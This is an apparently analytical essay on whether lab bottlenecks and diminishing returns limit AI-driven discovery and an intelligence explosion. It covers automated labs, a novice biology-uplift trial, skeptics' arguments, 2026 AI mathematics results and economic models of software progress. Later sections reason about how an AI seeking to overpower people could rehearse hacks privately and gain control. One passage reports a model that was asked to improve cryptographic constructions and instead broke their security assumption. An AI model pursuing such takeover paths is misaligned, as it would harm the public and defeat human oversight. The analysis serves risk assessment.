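Berkeley's A-Lab makes inorganic powders, such as candidate battery materials. It cost $2 million, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, and has three robotic arms and eight furnaces. Computers have predicted hundreds of thousands of materials that should exist, but finding out whether they can be made is slow. The lab's purpose is to test these predictions.

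The A-Lab became famous with a 2023 paper in *Nature*, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported on 17 days of independent operation. According to Chemistry World, the lab ran 21 experiments a day and produced 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the analysis, and joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University to examine it. The A-Lab had identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which involves firing X-rays at a powder and comparing the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target compound. Two different compounds can have very similar patterns. For example, the predicted compound might have two metals in separate, regular positions, while the actual powder has the same metals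 mixed at random and may be a material chemists have known for years. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, but conceded that a human could do a higher-quality analysis of the X-ray data, VentureBeat reported. In *Author Correction*, published more than two years after the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped a 41st compound, which the software's training data had included by mistake, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

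The A-Lab made at least 36 difficult compounds in 17 days, and people who doubt the bottleneck were right to expect this speed. But it took over two years to establish what the lab had produced, which supports the believers' view that fast production would not mean fast discovery. Very little of that time was spent waiting on physical processes. Reanalyzing 40 X-ray patterns takes days or weeks, and better software could do more of it, so the A-Lab's main weakness was interpreting experiments rather than running them.

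The laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). This figure measures throughput, and processing 100 times as many samples does not necessarily lead to 100 times as many discoveries. People still choose the direction of the research.

AI has made it even easier to propose candidate materials. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether language models can find materials that could carry heat out of computer chips. All seven models on its leaderboard, which date from earlier in 2026, found new materials by calculation, and the best averaged four per run. Only one of the seven produced a candidate with a plausible way of making it. The benchmark belongs to a company that sells materials discovery, and seven models on one problem are a narrow sample. Still,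 the results are what one would expect if proposing materials were getting easier much faster than making them.

### Stronger results in 2026

One of the best recent results comes from a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes how robots made metal powders, equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and a program learned which features of a catalyst mattered. The scientists could read the program's rules and edit them using their knowledge of chemistry. They found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks and estimated that conventional methods would have taken 60 weeks.

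That is a twelvefold speed-up, slightly more than the tenfold one that Amodei's forecast for biology requires. The 60 weeks are an estimate, since nobody ran the conventional search. The result fits what people who doubt the bottleneck expect, but tests in this field take only minutes, and people who believe in the bottleneck would also have expected automation to work best where tests are quick.

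Biology is a harder case. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that the language model GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described repeated rounds of experiments as the bottleneck in much of life science, and autonomous laboratories as a way to remove it. The task was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients, and the best amount of each depends on the amounts of the others.

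In each round, GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, software checked that the laboratory could make them, and machines mixed them in plates with 384 tiny wells. Most plates incubated for 20 hours before an instrument measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next batch. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per liter.

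Believers in the bottleneck might point out that even a model with wide knowledge of biochemistry needed tens of thousands of experiments for a 40% saving. GPT-5 designed its first 7,502 mixtures with no data to learn from, and didn't beat the record for this kind of plate until the fourth of six rounds. But slow reactions didn't hold the project back, because six rounds in sequence need only about five days of incubation, roughly 3% of the six months it took. Most of the time must have gone on the laboratory's limited capacity and on work that people had to do. Ginkgo's staff, for instance, reformulated ingredients that kept coming out of solution and bought others that GPT-5 had suggested.

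It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record, but they had also just improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. They compared their result with the published record, not with what a human team or an ordinary optimization program could have achieved using the same machines.

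GPT-5's notes contain better evidence of its judgment. Before it had seen the paper on the previous record, it recommended several of the cheap ingredients that had made that record possible. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people could learn more from existing knowledge than they have so far. In an earlier project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient, according to OpenAI, so its suggestions can sometimes lead to improvements much larger than 40%.

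The winning mixture also shows how a laboratory's equipment can limit what researchers learn. Smith and colleagues got the $422 figure from small tubes that staff had filled by hand, in which the mixture made about 3 grams of protein per liter. In the robots' 384-well plates it made only 0.29 grams per liter, probably because less oxygen reached it. Another top mixture made more than twice as much protein in the plates but cost slightly more per gram in the tubes. The robots were therefore optimizing a proxy for what the researchers cared about. The researchers also tried one of their mixtures on twelve other proteins and could detect nine of them, so the mixture works for many proteins but not all.

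### What cloud laboratories can and cannot do

Ginkgo's facility in Boston is a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. Each instrument, such as a centrifuge, an incubator or a machine for dispensing liquids, sits on its own cart with a robotic arm that moves samples in and out. A track carries the samples between carts. Customers can combine the instruments in many ways, as long as the experiment uses standard plates and steps the machines can already perform.

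Self-driving laboratories still need people. Ginkgo's staff wrote all of the machines' instructions for carrying out experiments, so GPT-5 chose what went into the wells but not what the laboratory did with them. Staff also prepared and loaded the ingredients and took away the used plates. GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have reduced costs further, but most were not for sale, so the project left those out. A laboratory that could make its own enzymes would have avoided this problem, but it would have needed more time and equipment.

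Restricting GPT-5 in this way had advantages. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a false sentence is merely undesirable, but a wrong command in a laboratory can break equipment or endanger people. Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two kinds of sugar.

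Automated laboratories also need someone on call. Sisson reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab at night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) explores a more hands-on approach, with people making repairs through remote-controlled robots. General-purpose robots might eventually make such repairs on their own, but for now these laboratories still need people nearby.

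The capacity of self-driving laboratories is growing. Carnegie Mellon University's shared facility has 60,000 square feet for robots and more than 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory*. On December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a program that pairs its researchers with Lila Sciences' robotic laboratories, Newsroom America reported. Demand can still exceed capacity. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates that should have incubated for 20 hours stayed in the incubator for up to 30.

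The public figures on cost are too scattered to show a trend. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. If so, replacing the remaining staff with better AI would save relatively little. A laboratory that ran ten times as many experiments would also need nearly ten times the supplies, unless it made each experiment smaller. Better AI could still save money by reducing the number of experiments needed.

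The successes so far also come from problems that suit the method. Each had a result that an instrument could measure within minutes or days, and in most of them the software could judge its progress by a single number. As Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, tests in biomedical research are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. No one has yet shown a self-driving laboratory making rapid progress on a problem like aging, where one cycle of the loop might take years. Researchers have mostly built these laboratories for fields where experiments are quick, so the laboratories' record is weak evidence of how severe the bottleneck is elsewhere.

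### Can AI make up for a lack of laboratory skill?

Most laboratories still depend on people to do experiments by hand, and much of what a good experimenter knows is hard to put into words. If AI can explain this knowledge well enough for beginners to succeed, skilled labor is less of a bottleneck than it seems. This matters for safety as well as science, because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon.

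Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test, a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All the participants had internet access, and about half were also given access to the leading AI models of mid-2025. They had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The judges did not know who had used AI.

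Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, even a doubling of the success rate could have gone undetected. On the easiest core task, growing human cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. People with AI also got further through the other core tasks on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

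For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, to predict the results before they were known. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists expected the highest success rates, 30% and 40%. So even people who knew laboratory work well underestimated how hard it is for beginners, and the outcome was much closer to what someone who believed in the bottleneck would have predicted.

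AI helps novices far more with work on a computer than with work at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on written questions and programming problems in biology, and those with AI were about four times as accurate, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). A written test score is therefore a poor guide to what the same person could do in a laboratory.

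Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported more worrying results. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The first finding is compatible with the trial, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. The second is in more tension with the trial, although some novices there also succeeded at hard tasks, with no clear difference between those who had AI and those who didn't.

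The trial's models are also well over a year old. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to a personal post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. The post's author, who helped run the trial, proposes holding such trials perhaps twice a year. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median prediction of 7% success with AI for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those numbers are low given how quickly AI has improved at other tasks, and a repeat with current models would show whether the forecasters have now overcorrected.

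## How much more can greater intelligence achieve?

Even if laboratories could run every experiment instantly, a superintelligence might not achieve much more than people do. The returns to intelligence (how much more someone can achieve with a given increase in cognitive ability) might be small. Skeptics have made this claim in several forms, and evidence against one form may not count against the others.

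Returns diminish when each gain in ability achieves less than the one before. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of an AI whose improvements halve each time, so that it never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. But diminishing returns don't always lead to a ceiling. If the improvements are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original level, they also shrink, but the total eventually passes any level. Doubling the original level takes three improvements, while multiplying it by ten takes more than 12,000.

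Beyond a hard limit, more ability achieves nothing. A careful child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a superintelligence could only draw against that child. Other skeptics deny that intelligence is one quantity, in which case "twice as intelligent" has no definite meaning. If they are right, a machine far ahead of people in algebra might not be ahead of them in politics, though their argument doesn't limit any particular ability.

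### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote the best-known early version of the argument, a 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review* called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they add that great conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them.

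In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that engineers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They used the complexity brake to argue that scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, the date the inventor Ray Kurzweil had given for the singularity.

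Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain is simpler than it looks. Allen and Greaves had written, in a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, that evolution shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing. Kurzweil argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He thought roughly half of that concerned the brain, which would make its design smaller than many computer programs.

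Advances in AI have made this dispute largely irrelevant. Allen and Greaves argued that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Companies instead built today's models by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and they still only partly understand how the models work. They didn't have to decode the brain's design either, whatever its size.

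The general point about science has held up better than the forecast. Specialization slows people down partly because each person must spend years learning one field. A model can learn from the literature of every field in a single training run, so it avoids that delay. Its progress would still slow if the difficulty of the problems grew faster than its ability, a possibility Walsh also raised.

### Growth curves

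Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from growth curves, reached a similar conclusion without considering what makes problems hard. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) argued that all real exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. For example, bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis also estimated that about one order of magnitude of growth remains. He thought that an exponential begins to look explosive, at a point Kurzweil called the "knee", no later than about 13% of the way to its ceiling. A process at 13% of its ceiling can grow to at most 7.7 times its current level.

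This estimate requires already knowing where the knee is. At 13% of the ceiling, a pure exponential would be about 15% above the S-curve, a gap that good data might reveal. At 1% of the ceiling, the gap is only 1%, and no record of technological progress is accurate enough to show it. Someone on the early part of the curve therefore can't tell whether the ceiling is ten or a thousand times higher. Modis may well be right that growth in machine intelligence will level off, but the curve so far doesn't show whether that will happen below human ability or far above it.

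Modis did make testable forecasts. In 2002 he fitted curves to milestones in the history of the universe and concluded that the growth of complexity had peaked around 1990, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, with twenty more years of data, he noted that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and said that none had appeared. But he was judging his own forecast, and someone else might count the rise of deep learning in those years as a milestone. His S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements including AI and robotics, so his forecast gives little reason to stop worrying about AI.

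### From intelligence to power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014). He objected that its argument for a rapid rise to superintelligence depends on treating intelligence as a single number, and he accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence makes a machine virtually omnipotent. MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom had claimed neither infinite intelligence nor omnipotence. MIRI was right, but Davis had another objection that doesn't depend on Bostrom having made either claim.

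Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans spectacular power. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expected the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between people and mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

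*Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern's essay against the skeptics, gives neuron counts that support both sides. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a human 86 billion and an elephant 267 billion. The elephant has nearly 4,000 times as many neurons as the mouse but almost no power over it, while humans, with a third as many as the elephant, dominate both. Neurons are a crude measure of intelligence, but the comparison suggests that power can stay almost flat over a huge range of brain sizes and then rise very steeply. Language and accumulated culture probably explain much of that rise. Nobody knows whether power would rise steeply again above the human level.

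Davis also doubted that a faster mind is a better one, since speed only saves time. A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. Walsh made the same point by arguing that a dog would not learn chess no matter how fast it thought. Both are right about what a mind can do eventually, but in a contest the slower side may not get the extra time.

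Small advantages can also be decisive in a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in each game. Ignoring draws, that makes it 99.8% likely to win a best-of-five match. The stronger side still wins almost every match even if each improvement adds less to its score than the last. But chess players start with equal pieces, while a machine competing with humanity would start with far fewer resources. Even a very strong chess player can lose when starting without a queen and both rooks.

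### Chaos as a limit on prediction

In forecasting, it's possible to calculate how quickly returns diminish. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. If the initial error is *e*, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, and errors double every *d* days, then the forecast lasts for

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 more days.

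The real atmosphere is even less predictable. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small-scale motions double faster than errors in large ones. Each refinement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after a few weeks. Here, as in Walsh's case, diminishing returns do lead to a hard limit. A superintelligence might forecast the weather better than people do, but it could not predict whether Paris will have rain on a particular afternoon next year.

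The usual reply is that an agent can often control or avoid what it cannot predict. Gwern cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture that the mathematician John von Neumann gave around 1950: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." If errors double every two days, an agent that measures and corrects daily only has to deal with errors that have grown by a factor of about 1.4. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, so a computer steadies them with many small adjustments a second. Avoiding the problem can be easier still. For example, a farmer with a greenhouse has less need for a weather forecast.

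This reply works best for an agent that already has power. Controlling an unstable process takes sensors and enough force in the right places, and more than seventy years after von Neumann's lecture nobody can control the weather. An AI that ran a country's factories and police could respond to surprises as they came up, but one still trying to gain that control would have fewer ways to respond, so the limits on prediction would matter more to it.

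### What computational complexity limits

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If every extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time. Walsh argued that even exponential improvement in machines is therefore not enough to solve some problems. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve them in every case, however long it runs.

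Most of these results concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need either. For example, nobody knows a method that is always fast for the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Even so, Gwern reports that programs have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million places that is within 0.05% of the shortest. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem too hard for rapid progress. Some versions of it are exponentially hard, but proteins in living things have evolved to fold reliably, and AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many of them.

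Walsh accepted that AI mostly relies on shortcuts of this kind, but maintained that there are limits to how good shortcuts can be. He was right, because for some problems even an approximate answer appears to be very hard to find. But these limits apply to people as well as machines. As Scott Aaronson put it in a passage that Gwern quotes, to defeat humanity robots would only need imperfect methods that are better than people's, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

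Many of the supposed limits are also unproved. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. After decades without a substantially faster method for either problem, researchers hypothesized that neither exponent could be lowered, and used these hypotheses to explain why many other problems seemed hard. Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues describe the 3SUM hypothesis as central to their field in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*. FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, accepted a paper called "3SUM Is Really Hard" for its 2026 meeting.

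Both hypotheses were disproved in October 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude had discovered the underlying algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it instead found a way to solve the problem whose difficulty was supposed to make them secure. The session produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. By October 14, Karingula and Lovett (2026) had developed a simpler proof with the help of a large group of AI agents, presented in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*.

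The practical gain so far is close to zero. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, and the new method has a fixed overhead that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Even without the overhead, the list's length would have to be a 377-digit number for the method to halve the work. They expect others to improve the exponents. They also list hypotheses that their method does not affect, including one about checking whether a logical formula can be true. Experts can therefore be wrong about a limit, but an AI that proves them wrong does not necessarily gain much power.

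### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best field for observing returns to intelligence alone, because a proof needs no laboratory or factory, so Kelly's argument that thinking can't replace experiments doesn't apply. Skeptics who believe in diminishing returns or a nearby hard limit should have expected AI's progress to slow as it approached the level of the best mathematicians.

AI continued to advance in mathematics in 2026. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and others had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026). In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid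 flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The Navier–Stokes agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours. Davis was right that speed only saves time, but here it would have saved about a century, since a single agent would have needed that long to do the same work in sequence. The figure also makes it harder to say what the result shows about intelligence, because some of the success may have come from having 10,000 capable agents rather than from each of them being cleverer than a person. This may not matter much for the risk argument, since a company that can run one such agent can usually run thousands.

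Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, followed in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code and several independently written programs checked the proof. The communities also confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. In Davis's summary of Bostrom, a machine that wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth and then the galaxy to get more computing power. The real proof took far less computing power, so at least one famous problem was much easier than the thought experiment implied.

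These results are strong evidence against a hard limit close to human ability, at least in mathematics. Walsh had allowed for this, writing that there was no reason to suppose that human intelligence is near such a limit. The results also count against the complexity brake, since mathematics is as specialized as any science. They are weaker evidence about diminishing returns, because they are only a few famous successes. Measuring returns would require comparing how much the models' ability increased with how much more they achieved, taking into account all the problems on which they failed.

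### Answers that no computer can check

Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check the answers. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give it a better than 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof, and the checker rejects every wrong one. If the checker instead accepts 1% of wrong answers, the same 5,000 attempts produce about five correct answers and 50 wrong ones that pass, so an answer that passes is right only about one time in eleven. More attempts don't improve those odds, so the AI needs a better checker or better first guesses.

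Without an automatic checker, mathematicians would have had to follow every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before accepting it, which might have taken years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finished a full computer check a day after the release. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by the following day and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

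Other fields vary in how closely they resemble mathematics. Programmers can test much of their code automatically. Hackers can often try each idea on a private copy of the target software, so large numbers of AI agents should be almost as useful for hacking as for proofs. The 3SUM session also shows that purely mathematical work can undermine a security assumption, although the cryptographic constructions involved were research proposals, not systems in everyday use.

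War, diplomacy and business strategy have no such checker. Results arrive late, luck affects them, and opponents adapt. People can't check their judgments in advance either, yet some are consistently better than others, so greater intelligence probably helps. AI might improve in these fields by learning from history, or because skills it acquires in mathematics and programming carry over. It is still unclear how far those skills carry over, and the proofs of 2026 provide little evidence either way. An AI that set out to overpower people could rehearse a computer break-in thousands of times in private, but it would have no way to rehearse against real governments, and a failed attempt would warn them.

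## Does AI research itself run into diminishing returns?

An intelligence explosion depends mainly on returns in AI research. A machine only slightly better than people at war or diplomacy could still set one off if each improvement made it sufficiently better at designing its successor. Chalmers called this condition the proportionality thesis. Economists have modeled it with a few quantities that they can try to estimate, and AI companies have begun to produce relevant data.

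### One system or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the best-known early argument about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, once it was good enough at AI design to improve itself, might become able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes this view: various people improve various technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears did for steam engines and steam engines for railroads. If AI advances through many small innovations spread across an economy, one project can't get far ahead alone,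 because it needs what others invent.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much faster AI research would go once AI did it, and about whether the gains would stay within one project. The scale of AI development in 2026 fits Hanson's view better. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. No small project has suddenly overtaken everyone else. But AI now helps the leading companies build the next AI, the loop Yudkowsky described.

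In a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much more intelligence an AI would gain by using the intelligence it already had to improve itself. Part of his evidence came from evolution. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains if each enlargement had brought much less benefit than the one before. This is some evidence about what extra intelligence achieves, but little evidence about whether improvements get harder to find, because no early human used a larger brain to design a better one. Yudkowsky called the subject an open problem.

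### Chollet and Thorstad

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defended a version of Hanson's position in a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that self-improving systems already exist, and that science is one of them, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists had grown exponentially, yet Chollet judged that science was advancing at a roughly steady pace. He thought that such systems meet more friction as they grow. In science, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and as the number of researchers grows, they spend more time keeping up with one another's work.

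The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) developed the objection further in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argued that it rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported, partly because good ideas become harder to find and the slowest part of a process tends to hold back the rest. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends the more modest claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. Both positions could be right, since progress might speed up severalfold for a few years and then level off.

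Chollet's comparison with science leaves out the fact that progress in AI can directly increase research effort. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Discoveries in physics do not create more physicists, and the number of scientists grew because governments, universities and companies hired more of them. AI progress could still slow if research gets harder faster than research effort grows.

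### A model of software progress

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. A common model in economics makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *L* is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but making the software four times as good halves it.

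Now suppose AI takes over the research, so that *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of software quality takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (ratio 2) | β = 1 (ratio 1) | β = 1.5 (ratio 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
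| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |

With a ratio of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them take only about 41 months. The model gives infinitely good software at that point, so it must stop being accurate before then. With a ratio of 0.67, the software never stops improving, but the tenth doubling takes more than 22 years.

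A ratio below 1 does not rule out a large burst of progress. Suppose the ratio is 0.67, and the arrival of AI researchers immediately multiplies research effort by ten. Growth becomes ten times as fast, then gradually slows to its original rate after about 26 months, when the software is 100 times as good. Chollet and Thorstad would be right that the feedback loop slows down, but people would have had only about two years to adjust to a hundredfold improvement.

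### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known measurements of diminishing returns to research in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (*American Economic Review*, 2020). Their most famous example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

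In the growth model, this figure counts against the skeptics who often cite it. Growth stays steady only if *L*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, so λ/β equals the number of times output doubles per doubling of research effort. Over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times, which gives a ratio of around 5. If better chips had supplied all the effort needed to design their successors, progress would have accelerated sharply, even though ideas were getting harder to find. The same calculation for the American economy as a whole gives a ratio of about a third, so ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others.

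Estimates for software fall between these extremes. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) report that Erdil and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and found it possible that the ratio is above 1, but that the data were imperfect and differed between kinds of software. Computing power also grew throughout the period that such estimates cover. If that growth caused much of the progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the ratio implies.

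### When computing power runs short

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as thought. How far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *K* is computing power for research, *L* is labor, and both have equal weight, then research output is

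(½*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / (½/*K* + ½/*L*). If *K* stays at 1 and *L* becomes enormous, the second term in the brackets vanishes and output approaches 2. Unlimited researchers with a fixed amount of computing power therefore only double the output. These are the figures that Amdahl's law gives for a job in which thinking takes half the time. (With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.)

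| Labor, with computing fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for an explosion in which software improves but computing power doesn't grow. If the elasticity is above 1, λ/β only has to exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, λ/β has to exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They considered that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

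They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from how companies' purchases changed with prices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and computing per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that the companies could replace one input with the other fairly easily.

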